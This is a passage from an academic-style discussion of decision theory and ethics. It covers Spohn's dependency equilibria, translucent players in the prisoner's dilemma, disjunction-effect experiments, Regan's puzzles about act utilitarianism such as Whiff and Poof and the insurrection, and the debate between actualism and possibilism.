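Such an assignment is a dependency equilibrium if, for each player, every act with a probability above zero has at least as high a conditional expected utility as any other act open to that player. Conditional expected utility is the V of the evidential rule, so each player follows that rule, and the players' probabilities must be consistent with one another.

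In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that Ann might do either act. Both must then have the same conditional expected utility, or she would never do the worse one. If q is the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann does, and r the probability that he cooperates given that she defects, this requires

2q = 1 + 2r, so q − r = ½.

Suppose also that each player cooperates with probability x. Bob's overall probability of cooperating is then xq + (1 − x)r, which must equal x. Substituting q − ½ for r leads to

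q = (1 + x)/2 and r = x/2.

Cooperating and defecting are both worth 1 + x. Each x between 0 and 1 gives one such equilibrium, and the table lists three of them.

| x | Both cooperate | Only Ann cooperates | Only Bob cooperates | Both defect | q | r | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
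| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Spohn also finds equilibria in which the players cooperate with different probabilities. In the most unequal of these, the players' expected payoffs are 2 and 1.

The equilibrium that interests Spohn most is joint cooperation, with x equal to 1. Each player then gets 2, and no other dependency equilibrium gives either of them more. But if Ann is certain to cooperate, the probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects is undefined, because computing it means dividing by zero. Spohn's official definition therefore uses a sequence of probability assignments that approaches the proposed equilibrium and gives every combination of acts some positive probability. In the limit, the acts the players actually do must be at least as good as the alternatives.

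Suppose joint cooperation has probability 0.98, joint defection 0.018, and each mixed outcome 0.001. Given that Ann defects, Bob cooperates with probability 0.001/0.019, or about 0.05. Defecting is worth about 1.1 for Ann, and cooperating almost 2. If the three small probabilities shrink towards zero in the same proportions, the comparison hardly changes, so joint cooperation qualifies.

Suppose instead that each mixed outcome has a probability of 0.009 and joint defection only 0.002. Given that Ann defects, Bob now cooperates with a probability of 0.009/0.011, or about 0.82, and defecting is worth about 2.6. This sequence also approaches joint cooperation, but along it Ann would do better by defecting. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. Whether Ann should cooperate therefore depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to cooperate given that she defects, even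 though she is certain that she won't. The definition allows the belief that supports cooperation but gives her no reason to hold it.

Dependency equilibrium also allows joint defection, since Spohn proves that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The theorem applies to Whiff and Poof too if we treat the value of the outcome as each agent's payoff. Both pushing is a dependency equilibrium, but so is the worse outcome in which neither pushes, because either agent would reduce the value from 6 to 0 by pushing alone.

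Dependency equilibrium makes a larger difference in the game of Hawk and Dove. Each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. When both players expect the same payoff, the most each can expect is 14/3 in a Nash equilibrium and 21/4 in a correlated equilibrium. In a dependency equilibrium, both can get 6.

Spohn admits that his equilibria look like "causal nonsense", because if Ann's probabilities depend on what Bob does and Bob's on what Ann does, each choice seems to cause the other. He answers that a correlation may instead point to a common cause. He treats a player's decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions, as the cause of her act, and supposes that something has jointly caused Ann's situation and Bob's. The players believe that their situations are entangled, not that there is a causal loop. Each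 is free to maintain the entanglement and cooperate or to break it and defect.

This explains how the correlation could exist, but a causal decision theorist will ask what happens to Bob if Ann breaks the entanglement. If their common cause has already led him to cooperate, he still cooperates, and she gets 3 instead of 2. Spohn thinks the usual models can't settle this because they represent the player's decision situation without treating it as an event with its own causes and effects. In models that do, he argues, there is a causal case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and the prisoner's dilemma is a two-sided version of that problem. He works out the causal analysis at length in Spohn (2003), *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*. Someone who counts only the effects of the act itself will probably not be persuaded, because Ann's decision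 situation doesn't influence Bob's either.

Spohn compares his proposal with a shorter argument by Lawrence Davis and Roy Sorensen. They argue that Ann and Bob are in the same situation, so they will act in the same way. The only possible outcomes are therefore joint cooperation and joint defection, and since both players prefer joint cooperation, both should cooperate. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, since two defectors also act in the same way. Bonanno reports the standard causal objection that even if both players are certain to act alike, it remains causally possible for one to defect alone, and a player must consider that possibility when she compares her acts.

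Economists had an earlier theory of the same kind about two competing firms. Each firm set its output assuming that its rival would adjust in response. James Friedman, reviewing that theory in 1983, concluded that this assumption makes no sense when the firms decide simultaneously and only once, and he reinterpreted the theory as describing adjustment over time. Spohn hopes his account of common causes answers the objection, but he doesn't claim it rescues the older theory.

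### Players who may detect each other's intentions

In another group of models, the other player might respond because he finds out what she is going to do. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued brings a heavy penalty. Each firm first discusses its decision with its board, and news of the discussion may leak. Suppose suing gains a firm 1, being sued costs it 20, and there is a 10% chance that its rival will hear of the plan and sue in return. The expected loss from retaliation is then 2, which is more than the gain, so a firm that otherwise expects not to be sued should not sue. Individuals may have the same worry if they think guilt shows on their faces.

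Halpern and Pass call such players "translucent". Their model includes a function that takes a state, a player and a different act for her, and returns the state that would result if she switched. If her switch would set off a chain of reactions, the function returns the state after the reactions have settled. Halpern and Pass note that earlier work on counterfactuals in games, including Stalnaker's, used only models in which the other players' strategies stay the same when one player switches.

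They then ask which acts are possible if everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would remain rational even if she switched, everyone believes that the others believe this, and so on. If the function always leaves the other players' strategies and beliefs unchanged, the possible acts are those that standard theory calls rationalizable, which in the prisoner's dilemma means only defecting. If the function can be anything, players can reject an act only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative, and they repeat this test on the acts that remain. Cooperating survives the test in every prisoner's dilemma, because its best payoff, from joint cooperation (2 here), is always higher than the worst payoff of defecting, from joint defection (1 here).

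When the other player's response could follow any pattern, dominance excludes only acts that are bad under all patterns. The choice among the remaining acts depends on the players' beliefs. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), part of a body of work called non-Nashian game theory, also assumes that players would remain rational if they switched acts. Unlike Halpern and Pass, it assumes that players predict each other perfectly.

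Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. In their model, a player intends to cooperate and believes that her partner will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switched to defecting, her partner would notice with probability d and defect. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is worth 2β. If she defected, he would cooperate with probability (1 − d)β, so defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − d)β. Cooperating is at least as good when

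2β ≥ 1 + 2β − 2dβ, or dβ ≥ ½.

If she is sure that her partner will cooperate unless he notices a defection, β is 1 and she should cooperate when the probability of detection is at least 0.5. If β is 0.8, that probability has to be at least 0.625. If β is below 0.5, she should defect even if detection is certain, because her partner is too unlikely to cooperate even if she does.

The dependence here is causal, because her intention produces a leak or a guilty look, which the partner notices and acts on. A follower of causal decision theory who had these beliefs would cooperate too, just as she would against the actor who watches her hand in Leslie's example. The model therefore shows only that game theorists can do without the assumption of constant patterns, not that a twin's choice can depend on one's own without any causal influence.

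An appendix to *Translucent Players* (2016) develops an equilibrium for such players that allows everything Nash equilibrium allows and more. It still excludes outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, because the cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting, however the other player responded.

In most experiments the players are anonymous and use computers, so nobody can see anyone's guilt. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people form their beliefs in everyday life, where others often do notice a change of plan, and apply them in the laboratory, where they are "arguably inappropriate". They cite experiments in which pictures of watching eyes led people to litter less and contribute more to a common fund. On this explanation, people who cooperate are mistaken about what others can detect but rational by Bonanno's definition.

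The model also fits some patterns found in experiments. If cooperating costs a player c and gives her partner b, the general condition for cooperating is dβb ≥ c. The model therefore predicts that people cooperate more when the benefit is large compared with the cost, as they do. In one experiment that Capraro and Halpern cite, the benefit was ten times the cost and nearly 80% cooperated. In a public goods game, where each player can put a dollar into a fund and every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each player, a player whose dβ is 0.25 should contribute if there are at least five players. Each additional player is one more person who might keep his own dollar if he notices that she kept hers. Experiments have found that people contribute more in larger groups.

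None of this establishes that people believe they are translucent. Capraro and Halpern concede that an older model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin predicts the same regularities in these games. In that model, people care about the total payoff and the payoff of whoever gets least, as well as their own. Capraro and Halpern call for experiments on whether people hold such beliefs about detection.

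### Experiments with the other player's move known and unknown

If people cooperate because they think the other player would respond to their choice, they should stop cooperating once they know what he has done. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky compared people's choices in prisoner's dilemmas when they knew that the opponent had defected, when they knew that he had cooperated, and when they didn't know his move. Many participants defected in both cases where they knew his move but cooperated when they didn't. Capraro and Halpern report that, overall, 10% of people cooperated when they knew the opponent's move and 37% cooperated when they didn't.

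This appears to violate Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which someone who would prefer an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it hadn't, should prefer it when they don't know. Tversky and Shafir call such violations the disjunction effect. But the principle is plausible only if the event doesn't depend on the choice. The moviegoer who pays the extortionist is right to violate it, because paying protects her windshield. Similarly, it isn't inconsistent for people who think their opponent's move depends on theirs to defect when they know the opponent's move and cooperate when they don't.

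Shafir and Tversky describe something close to this as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their own reasoning influenced other people's while knowing that it doesn't. Capraro and Halpern see their model as one way to make the idea precise, because an opponent whose move is already known can no longer react to signs that a player plans to defect. An evidential decision theorist would expect the same pattern from people who think that others choose as they do. Once a player knows the other's move, her own choice gives her no more evidence about it, so she should defect.

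Shafir and Tversky's main explanation is simpler. People who don't know the opponent's move don't think through what they would want in each case, so they never notice that they would defect in both. Shu Li and colleagues proposed instead that people who don't know the move focus less on differences in their own payoffs and more on differences in the opponent's.

Several groups have examined the effect since 1999. In one of the latest experiments, reported in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026), 72 students each played 150 rounds, 50 in each condition. The payoffs varied from round to round but always formed a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters told the students that a computer network was matching them with anonymous opponents, though there were none.

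| What the player knew | Defected | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Nothing about the opponent's move | 64.1% | 35.9% |

The effect appeared again but was smaller. Players cooperated about 11 percentage points more often when they didn't know the opponent's move than they did on average in the two other conditions, compared with 27 points in Shafir and Tversky's figures. Even 11 points may be too high, because the experimenters excluded 19 of their original 91 students for answering very fast or with unusual consistency. This may have removed students who defected in every round, whose answers are perfectly consistent and show no disjunction effect.

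The first two rows show that some players cooperated even when they knew whether the opponent had cooperated or defected. They can't have been hoping that he would match them, because he had already moved. Much of the cooperation in this experiment must therefore have another source, such as concern for the other player or inattention over 150 rounds. A belief about the opponent's response could explain at most the extra cooperation when his move was unknown.

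The experimenters attribute that extra cooperation partly to intuition. Using response times as well as choices, they estimated how strongly each student leaned towards cooperating before weighing the options, and how strongly the weighing then favoured defection. When students didn't know the opponent's move, their initial leaning changed and the weighing favoured defection less. The change in the weighing accounted for more of the effect. These measurements don't show what the students were thinking while weighing the options. We would expect weaker support for defecting from students who hadn't considered both cases, and also from students who suspected that their opponent would choose as they did.

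To tell these apart, experimenters could ask players how likely the opponent is to cooperate if they cooperate and how likely if they defect. Different answers would be evidence of a belief in matching, though players might mean only that their own choice is a clue to what people generally do. Experimenters could also have players first say what they would do if they knew the opponent had cooperated, and what they would do if they knew he had defected. Tversky and Shafir tried this kind of reminder with other choices in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), and found that people who were aware of their preference in each case kept to the sure-thing principle. If the same reminder stopped people cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, that would suggest they hadn't thought the matter through. Players who believed that their opponent would match them could agree that they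 would defect in both known cases and still cooperate when they didn't know his move.

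## Act utilitarians who would comply whatever the others did

Whiff and Poof share a goal, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each is also an act utilitarian. Poof's being an act utilitarian might seem to determine how he would respond to each of Whiff's acts, even if the two have nothing else in common.

### Two ways for both to satisfy AU

Suppose both push. If Whiff had not pushed while Poof did, the result would have been 0 instead of 10, so Whiff has satisfied AU, and so has Poof for the same reason. Now suppose neither pushes. If Whiff had pushed alone, the result would have been 0 instead of 6, so he has again satisfied AU, and so has Poof. Yet the result is 4 units worse than the best they could have produced.

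Regan calls AU "indeterminate" in cases like this. If we know only that everyone satisfies AU, we can't infer what they did or how good the result was. He credits Allan Gibbard with using essentially the same example in 1965. Neither Whiff nor Poof has made a mistake, so this objection differs from the familiar complaint that people who try to follow AU will make mistakes.

Regan thinks the problem also arises with voting, paying taxes, saving resources during a shortage and walking on the grass. If so many people cross a lawn that it is ruined anyway, one more crossing does no harm, and each person who takes the short cut satisfies AU. They would also all satisfy AU if they followed the best pattern, in which only a few people cross.

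Some defenders of AU have thought it obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. J. L. Mackie argued that rational and well-meaning agents who understood the situation and each other would act as if they had planned it together. Regan replied that this argument doesn't use AU. Perhaps it is obvious what the two should do, but if Poof doesn't push, then under AU Whiff shouldn't push either.

An agreement doesn't necessarily help. Suppose they agree to push. Each should keep the agreement if the other does and break it if the other breaks it, so they both satisfy AU if they both break it. Breaking it would violate AU if a single breach did enough damage to a general practice of keeping agreements, but everyone can satisfy AU without such a practice existing. Where people generally ignore their agreements, one person may achieve nothing by keeping hers.

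### The argument that Poof would match Whiff

A better argument does use AU. Whiff reasons that if he pushes, pushing will be the right act for Poof under AU. Since Poof is an act utilitarian, he will push, and the result will be 10. If Whiff doesn't push, not pushing will be the right act for Poof, so he won't push, and the result will be 6. Whiff should therefore push. Poof can reason the same way, so both push.

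Whiff's two conditionals about Poof can't be merely material, so Regan next asks whether they follow, in a stronger sense, from the premise that Poof is an act utilitarian. The premise might mean that Poof does his best to follow AU, but then he could fail. It might instead mean that Poof satisfies AU, so that his act is the best one in the circumstances. But if neither pushes, Poof satisfies AU even if he wouldn't have pushed whatever Whiff did. So satisfying AU doesn't imply that he would have pushed if Whiff had.

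Whiff therefore needs a stronger premise, that Poof would satisfy AU whatever Whiff did. Regan calls someone who is guaranteed to do this a perfect act utilitarian. He points out that nothing in the description of the case makes Poof one, so adding this assumption changes the case. It is easy to add by accident because the question was what happens when everyone satisfies AU. But we can answer that question just by checking, in each of the table's four cells, whether each agent's act was the best available. We don't have to assume that an agent who passes this test in one cell would also have passed it in another.

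Regan rejects the suggestion that we should judge AU by how well a world of perfect act utilitarians would do, partly because there are no such people. He thinks the ideal that AU implies is a world in which everyone satisfies it, not one in which everyone would have satisfied it whatever anyone else had done. This is a fair reply to someone who defends AU by describing an ideal world, but it doesn't show that Whiff should ignore Poof's perfection when Poof really is perfect.

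### Whether each would determine the other

Regan also objects that there couldn't be two perfect act utilitarians who each make a single choice. Saying that Poof would satisfy AU whatever Whiff did seems to him to amount to saying that Whiff can cause Poof's behaviour, though he admits he can't prove this. If both are perfect, Whiff's act would then cause Poof's act and be caused by it. Even if "cause" is too strong a word, each choice would somehow determine the other, and he finds this paradoxical too.

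Two conditionals can both be true without circular causation, which would be a serious problem. When both of Pearl's executioners fire on the captain's signal, a person who backtracks will say that X would not have fired if Y had not, and that Y would not have fired if X had not, even though neither shot causes the other. Whiff's argument requires only that certain conditionals about Poof be true, but the word "determine" makes this sound like a causal claim.

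In a note, Regan considers whether a common cause could explain how Whiff's and Poof's choices depend on each other. He replies that explaining a whole world of perfect act utilitarians this way would require assuming that outside causes determine everything people do. He also doubts that a common cause would make it true that Poof would satisfy AU "whatever" Whiff did, unless causes could work backwards in time. This doubt is justified if we hold the past fixed. A backtracking reading avoids the paradox because it allows that the past would have been different if Whiff had acted differently, without supposing that Whiff's act changes the past. Whiff would still need a reason to use that reading in deciding what to do.

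A subtler difficulty arises if both agents are perfect. Whiff argues that if he didn't push, the right act for Poof would be not to push either. This is true only if Whiff would still not have pushed had Poof pushed. But Whiff is supposed to respond to Poof as well. If Whiff would have pushed too, Poof could have achieved 10 by pushing, and so should have pushed. Whiff's responsiveness thus seems to undermine the conditional about Poof that his argument relies on.

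The assumption can still be consistent. Suppose that both in fact push, and that if either had not pushed, neither would have. Each then has a choice between 10 and 6, and satisfies AU by pushing. Suppose also that, in the situation where neither pushes, each would have left his button alone even if the other had pushed. Pushing would then have led to 0, so both satisfy AU in that situation too. So in the actual situation each would have satisfied AU whatever the other did, which makes both perfect. The standard account of conditionals allows this because a conditional that is true in the actual situation can be false in an imagined one.

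Two perfect act utilitarians can never both leave their buttons alone. Suppose they did. If Whiff had pushed instead, Poof would have satisfied AU by pushing too (leaving aside the odd case in which Whiff would have stopped pushing because Poof pushed). Whiff's pushing would therefore have led to 10, so he failed to satisfy AU by not pushing, and the same reasoning applies to Poof. Two perfect act utilitarians must therefore both push, as the argument says, though neither causes the other to do so. But to find out what would have happened if Whiff had not pushed, we have to imagine that at least one of them was less than perfect, and their actual perfection doesn't tell us how that agent would then have behaved.

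Regan's reply also fits badly with his own definition of an agent's situation, under which the only relevant fact about people the agent can't influence is what they actually do. By that definition, if Poof doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't push, even if Poof would have pushed if Whiff had. Yet Regan allows in his reply that if Poof would satisfy AU whatever Whiff did, this would bear on what Whiff ought to do. These positions are compatible only if every fact about what one agent would do if the other acted differently is a fact about influence, which Regan couldn't prove. If he had kept to the definition, he could have dismissed the argument at once, because the case stipulates that neither agent influences the other.

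### When complying means acting differently

In Whiff and Poof's table, someone who resembles Whiff and someone who complies with AU would respond to him in the same way, but in another of Regan's tables they would not.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 4 | 0 |

He uses it against an argument from symmetry. According to this argument, Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so AU must require the same act of both, and the best act they could both do is to push. In this table, the value is 3 if both push. Neither then satisfies AU, holding the other's act fixed, because either could have raised the value to 4 by not pushing. Both satisfy AU only if they act differently, with exactly one pushing, and that also produces the best result. So in this case, both satisfying AU is enough for the best result.

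If Poof would match Whiff because the two are alike, pushing is worth 3 and not pushing is worth 0, so Whiff should push. If Poof would instead satisfy AU whatever Whiff did, he would leave his button alone if Whiff pushed and push if Whiff didn't, so both of Whiff's options are worth 4.

| Why Poof responds to Whiff | Whiff pushes | Whiff does not push |
|---|---|---|
| He is like Whiff | 3 (Poof pushes) | 0 (Poof does not push) |
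| He would satisfy AU whatever Whiff did | 4 (Poof does not push) | 4 (Poof pushes) |

"Poof is an act utilitarian just like me" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that Poof reasons as Whiff does and will reach the same decision, or that Poof will do whatever is best given Whiff's act. Poof can't do both in this case, because if Whiff didn't push, Poof would have to push to satisfy AU, but someone exactly like Whiff would not push.

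J. J. C. Smart suggested that in cases like this each agent should randomise, using the probability that it would be best for everyone to use. If each pushes with probability p, independently of the other, both push with probability p² and exactly one pushes with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected value is

3p² + 4 × 2p(1 − p) = 8p − 5p²,

which is highest when p is 0.8, where it equals 3.2. Two people who are alike would do slightly better this way than by both pushing, but not as well as two who could rely on acting differently. Regan finds the suggestion attractive but denies that it follows from AU.

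If neither can influence the other, we also need to explain why Poof would do the opposite of what Whiff does. Perhaps an organiser writes "push" on one note and "don't push" on another, and gives each agent one. Suppose Whiff gets the first note and pushes. On a backtracking reading, he would have failed to push only if he had received the other note, and Poof would then have pushed. If we instead hold the past fixed, Poof would still not have pushed, and the result would have been 0. Whiff satisfies AU by following his note on either reading, since pushing leads to 4, the highest value in the table. The organiser's influence on both agents helps them whichever conditionals they accept.

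### The insurrection

The same argument applies to a large group. Gerald Barnes suggested a case in which people could overthrow a dictator only by rising up together. In Regan's version, the dictator rules 1,000 people and will fall if 500 of them revolt. If fewer revolt, he will execute the rebels and stay in power. His secret police make planning impossible, so only a spontaneous revolt can succeed. Barnes's point is that if nobody revolts, everybody satisfies AU, because no one could have overthrown the dictator alone.

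Jan Narveson replied that someone should start the revolt by running through the streets with a gun. Regan points out that nobody would follow if the others were all selfish and cautious, if they all wanted to satisfy act utilitarianism but each believed that the others were selfish, or if they all mistakenly thought that even a successful revolt would do more harm than good. Narveson therefore has to assume that people have the right motives and information, that they know this about each other, that they know that the others know it, and so on. Even then, it doesn't follow that one person's example would bring out 499 others.

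Regan then constructs an argument on Narveson's behalf. If 499 people had revolted, one more would make the revolt succeed, so under AU someone else should join. If 498 had revolted, a 499th would lead a 500th to join and the revolt would succeed, so under AU the 499th should join too. Repeating this step leads back to the conclusion that someone should revolt even if nobody else has.

Regan objects that the argument puts people in an order that doesn't exist, because in a spontaneous revolt many people act at once and nobody is the 499th to join. If people did join one at a time and could see how many had already joined, each response in this chain would be an ordinary effect of the earlier acts. The argument might then be a good one, provided that everyone would do what AU requires at each step.

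His last version doesn't use an order. He assumes that all 1,000 people are perfect act utilitarians, and that they all satisfy AU in only two kinds of outcome, those where exactly 500 people revolt and those where nobody does. (A 501st rebel would take a risk without affecting the result.) Suppose that nobody revolts, and pick any person, say Spartacus. If he had revolted, everyone would still have satisfied AU. The number of rebels would then have been 500, since it would not have been zero, and the dictator would have fallen. Spartacus therefore violates AU by staying at home. So perfect act utilitarians would not all stay at home.

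Regan accepts this argument given its assumptions, but he thinks those assumptions are extraordinary, since under them one person's act would determine the acts of 499 others for no reason except that everyone is a perfect act utilitarian. As with Whiff and Poof, the argument strictly requires only that everyone would still have satisfied AU if Spartacus had revolted, not that he would have caused anything. This requirement fails if we hold the past fixed, because he would have revolted alone and died.

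Similarity between the people wouldn't make the conditional true either. If the other 999 would do whatever Spartacus did, all 1,000 would have revolted, and the dictator would have fallen, but 500 people would have taken an unnecessary risk. For exactly 500 people to revolt, something would have to divide the population in half, like the organiser's two notes, and the case includes nothing like that. We also can't say of any particular neighbour that she would have joined Spartacus, only that 499 people would have. The standard account of conditionals can allow this, because several situations may be equally near. But this indeterminacy suggests that the conditional is true only by stipulation, and that nothing about these people would explain why.

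### Does the best pattern always satisfy AU?

Although AU doesn't guarantee the best result, Regan proves that it is always compatible with it. He calls this the consistency claim. If the members of a group are acting in a way that produces the best consequences the group can produce, given the behaviour of everyone outside it, then every member satisfies AU. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the group is producing the best consequences it can, but one member, Smith, does not satisfy AU.
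2. Then Smith could have done something else that would have had better consequences, allowing for any changes his act would have caused in what other people did.
3. If he had done it, the group's behaviour would have had better consequences than it actually has. So the group is not producing the best consequences it can, which contradicts the supposition.

A related proof shows that act utilitarians can't face a prisoner's dilemma with one another. An act is dominant if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative, whatever the others do. If each agent has a dominant act, and the agents switch to these acts one by one from any pattern of behaviour, no switch lowers total utility, because all the agents' acts are judged by that same total. The pattern in which everyone does her dominant act is therefore at least as good as any other. This reasoning fails in an ordinary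 prisoner's dilemma because a switch that is better for one player can be worse for the other.

Step 2 of the first proof mentions only what Smith's act would cause. If AU also includes non-causal conditionals, the claim can fail. Suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, but Poof would have pushed if Whiff had, without any influence from Whiff. Whiff counts as a group of one. Given that Poof doesn't push, the best result this group can produce is 6, and Whiff produces it by not pushing. But if he had pushed, the result would have been 10, so he doesn't satisfy AU.

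This happens because we held Poof's act fixed when judging what the group could do, but let it vary when judging Whiff. If we use the same conditionals for both, and there is always a single nearest situation, the proof works again. Take the nearest situation in which Smith acts differently, and call the group's behaviour there the new pattern. Smith acts differently in every situation where the group follows the new pattern, so none of those situations can be nearer than this one. This situation is therefore also what would have happened if the group had followed the new pattern, so if Smith could have done better, the group could have too.

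Regan also concludes from his proof that, as long as the group has a best pattern of behaviour, there is at least one pattern in which everyone satisfies AU. This conclusion is less secure, because Gustafsson (2019) argues in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?* that even a single agent may have no way of satisfying a theory like AU.

His example is a choice between becoming an investment banker and becoming a voluntary worker. The agent becomes a banker because she is selfish, and she does little good with her money. Let the value of this outcome be 1. In the nearest situation in which she becomes a voluntary worker, she is less selfish, and the value is 2. So becoming a banker was wrong. But if she had been that less selfish person, then in the nearest situation in which she became a banker, she would still have been unselfish and given a lot of money away, with a value of 3.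 So whichever option she chose, her choice would have been wrong, because the other option would have been better.

The consistency claim still holds, because she does not produce the best consequences she can in either career. But judged from her actual situation, voluntary work is her best option (2 against 1), yet she would not have satisfied AU by choosing it. Regan's further conclusion therefore requires that each option's value stay the same whichever one the agent takes.

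Stipulating the values in the table doesn't guarantee this, as a variation on Whiff and Poof shows. Suppose the two usually think alike, but today Whiff pushes on a whim while Poof doesn't, and the result is 0. If Whiff had not pushed, he would have been thinking as usual, and neither would have pushed, for a result of 6. So pushing was wrong. But with Whiff thinking as usual, Poof would have pushed if Whiff had, for a result of 10. So not pushing would also have been wrong, because Poof's response pattern would have been different even though the table was the same.

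Both examples depend on letting the agent's state of mind differ along with her act. On a reading that allows only a small miracle at the moment of choice, if the banker had become a voluntary worker, she would still have been selfish, and the nearest situation to that one in which she became a banker would be the actual one. Gustafsson rejects this reading because he thinks it implausible to assess an option by imagining that the agent chooses it against her own judgement, beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to know what follows from an act can reply that the agent's state of mind in choosing it needn't be coherent, but this reply works only for those who already have a reason to keep the past fixed.

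The example also assumes that the same two careers are open to the agent whichever she chooses. Gustafsson mentions a case from Wlodek Rabinowicz in which this kind of assumption may fail. Brown tries to lift a 100-pound weight and succeeds. In the nearest situation in which he doesn't lift it, he may have tried and failed, and on a common analysis of ability he could not have lifted it there. So what an agent is able to do can depend on what she does, and then we can't always compare the same list of acts across situations.

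### Whether they would have done better by failing to comply

Several philosophers have objected that a group can satisfy act utilitarianism (AU) and still produce a poor result. Almeida (1994), in *Collective Rationality and Simple Utilitarian Theories*, credits some of the most important versions of this objection to Regan, Fred Feldman and Sobel (1985, *Everyone's conforming to a rule*). Almeida accepts that such cases exist but denies that the group would have done better if its members had not done what AU required.

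His reply applies easily to Whiff and Poof. If neither pushes, AU requires each not to push. If Whiff alone had failed to comply, he would have pushed by himself, and the result would have been 0 instead of 6. If both had pushed, the result would have been 10, but AU would then have required each of them to push, so both would have complied. Almeida says that they might have had different obligations, and that fulfilling those would have been better than fulfilling their actual ones. But whichever obligations they have, they do better by fulfilling them than by failing to, and he concludes that complying is collectively rational.

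Almeida's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that act utilitarians would sometimes be better off as a group if they disobeyed AU. But it doesn't answer Regan, who complains instead that two agents can settle for 6 when they could have had 10, and that AU gives us no grounds for criticising either of them.

Like the consistency claim, the reply requires care with conditionals. If Poof would have pushed if Whiff had, then AU, applied with that conditional, required Whiff to push, and he failed to comply by not pushing. It would be a mistake to hold Poof's act fixed when working out what AU required of Whiff, but let it vary when asking what would have happened if Whiff had acted differently. Whiff would then seem to have been required not to push, even though pushing would have led to an outcome worth 10.

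Another response is to apply AU to the pair as well as to each agent. Tännsjö (1998), in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, holds that collective actions exist and can be right or wrong. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the pair has acted wrongly, because together they could have produced 10. Tännsjö argues that if all agents, individual and collective, did their utilitarian duty, the outcome would be the best possible. Evaluating the pair doesn't require asking how Poof would respond to Whiff, since both of their acts belong to a single option. But it doesn't help Whiff decide what to do. If Poof wouldn't push no matter what Whiff did, Whiff's own duty is still not to push, and the pair will have acted wrongly even though neither member has.

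## Agents whose failures excuse each other

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes his button, and neither would have pushed it whatever the other did. Both then satisfy AU, and the result is 6, although together they could have produced 10.

Disputes about how to read conditionals make no difference here because, by stipulation, neither agent would push, whatever the other did. Even someone who thinks that a causally independent agent can match one's choice has to agree that these two wouldn't. Perhaps neither Whiff nor Poof cares what happens. Each one's indifference then makes it right for the other not to push.

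### Two doctors who stay away

The philosopher David Estlund presented a medical version of the problem in 2017. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart 2023) describes a version in which a patient will die of a tumour unless two doctors, Slice and Patch, both come in and operate. She will die painlessly if neither comes, but if only one comes, he will raise her hopes for nothing and her death will be agonising. Each doctor knows that even if he came, the other would stay away. Fullhart's doctors are at home looking after sick children, but we can also imagine them playing golf.

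The outcomes have the same order as Whiff and Poof's. Both coming is best, neither coming is second best, and one coming alone is worst. Slice ought not to come, because he would only make the patient's death worse. She died because Slice and Patch, who together could have saved her, preferred to play golf. Yet if her family complained, each could truthfully answer that his coming would have done harm.

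In "Group Morality" (1987), Frank Jackson argues that a group can act wrongly even though each member acts rightly, as Tännsjö later did. On this view, Slice and Patch have together acted wrongly by staying away. Fullhart counts Jackson's paper among the defences of moral theories that can defeat their own aims.

If Slice and Patch had not both stayed away, it may be that one of them would have come alone, which is worse. So to conclude that the pair acted wrongly, we have to compare what they did with the best they could have done, even though they would not have done it. This differs from how we judged Slice individually, which was by what Patch would do rather than what Patch could do.

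Another question is who is subject to the requirement to operate. In *The Puzzle of Plural Obligation*, Estlund (2019) considers moral requirements on several people who don't form a group agent, such as a company or a state. The idea is that such a requirement could hold whether or not it obligates any of those people individually. Estlund needs such requirements for his theory of justice, and he insists that its principles apply to people in the real, imperfect world. But if Slice and Patch are together required to operate and neither is individually required to, it is hard to say whom we should blame.

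### What people would freely do

Patch could come to the hospital, but he wouldn't. Philosophers have mostly used cases about one person at different times to discuss whether such facts should limit what someone ought to do. In an example that goes back to Holly Goldman (1978), Professor Procrastinate is the best person to comment on a student's job talk. If he accepted and wrote his comments on time, the student would give an excellent talk. But if he accepted, he wouldn't write them, and the talk would go terribly. If he declined, a colleague would help her and the talk would be mediocre. Suppose the excellent, terrible and mediocre talks are worth 10, 0 and 6.

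According to actualism, an agent ought to do an act if she can do it and what would happen if she did is better than what would happen if she didn't. The professor therefore ought to decline. According to possibilism, an agent ought to do an act if it is part of the best course of action she can carry out, so he ought to accept and then write the comments.

Actualism seems too lenient, since the professor escapes a duty only because he would neglect it. Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, add that actualists arbitrarily treat some facts as excuses and not others. Suppose the professor is going to accept. Actualists don't think this excuses him from declining, since he can decline. But they excuse him from writing the comments because he wouldn't write them, even though he can. Cohen and Timmerman propose comparing all the courses of action an agent would carry out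 if he formed intentions he can form now. If the professor can now form an intention that would lead him to accept and then write the comments, he ought to do both.

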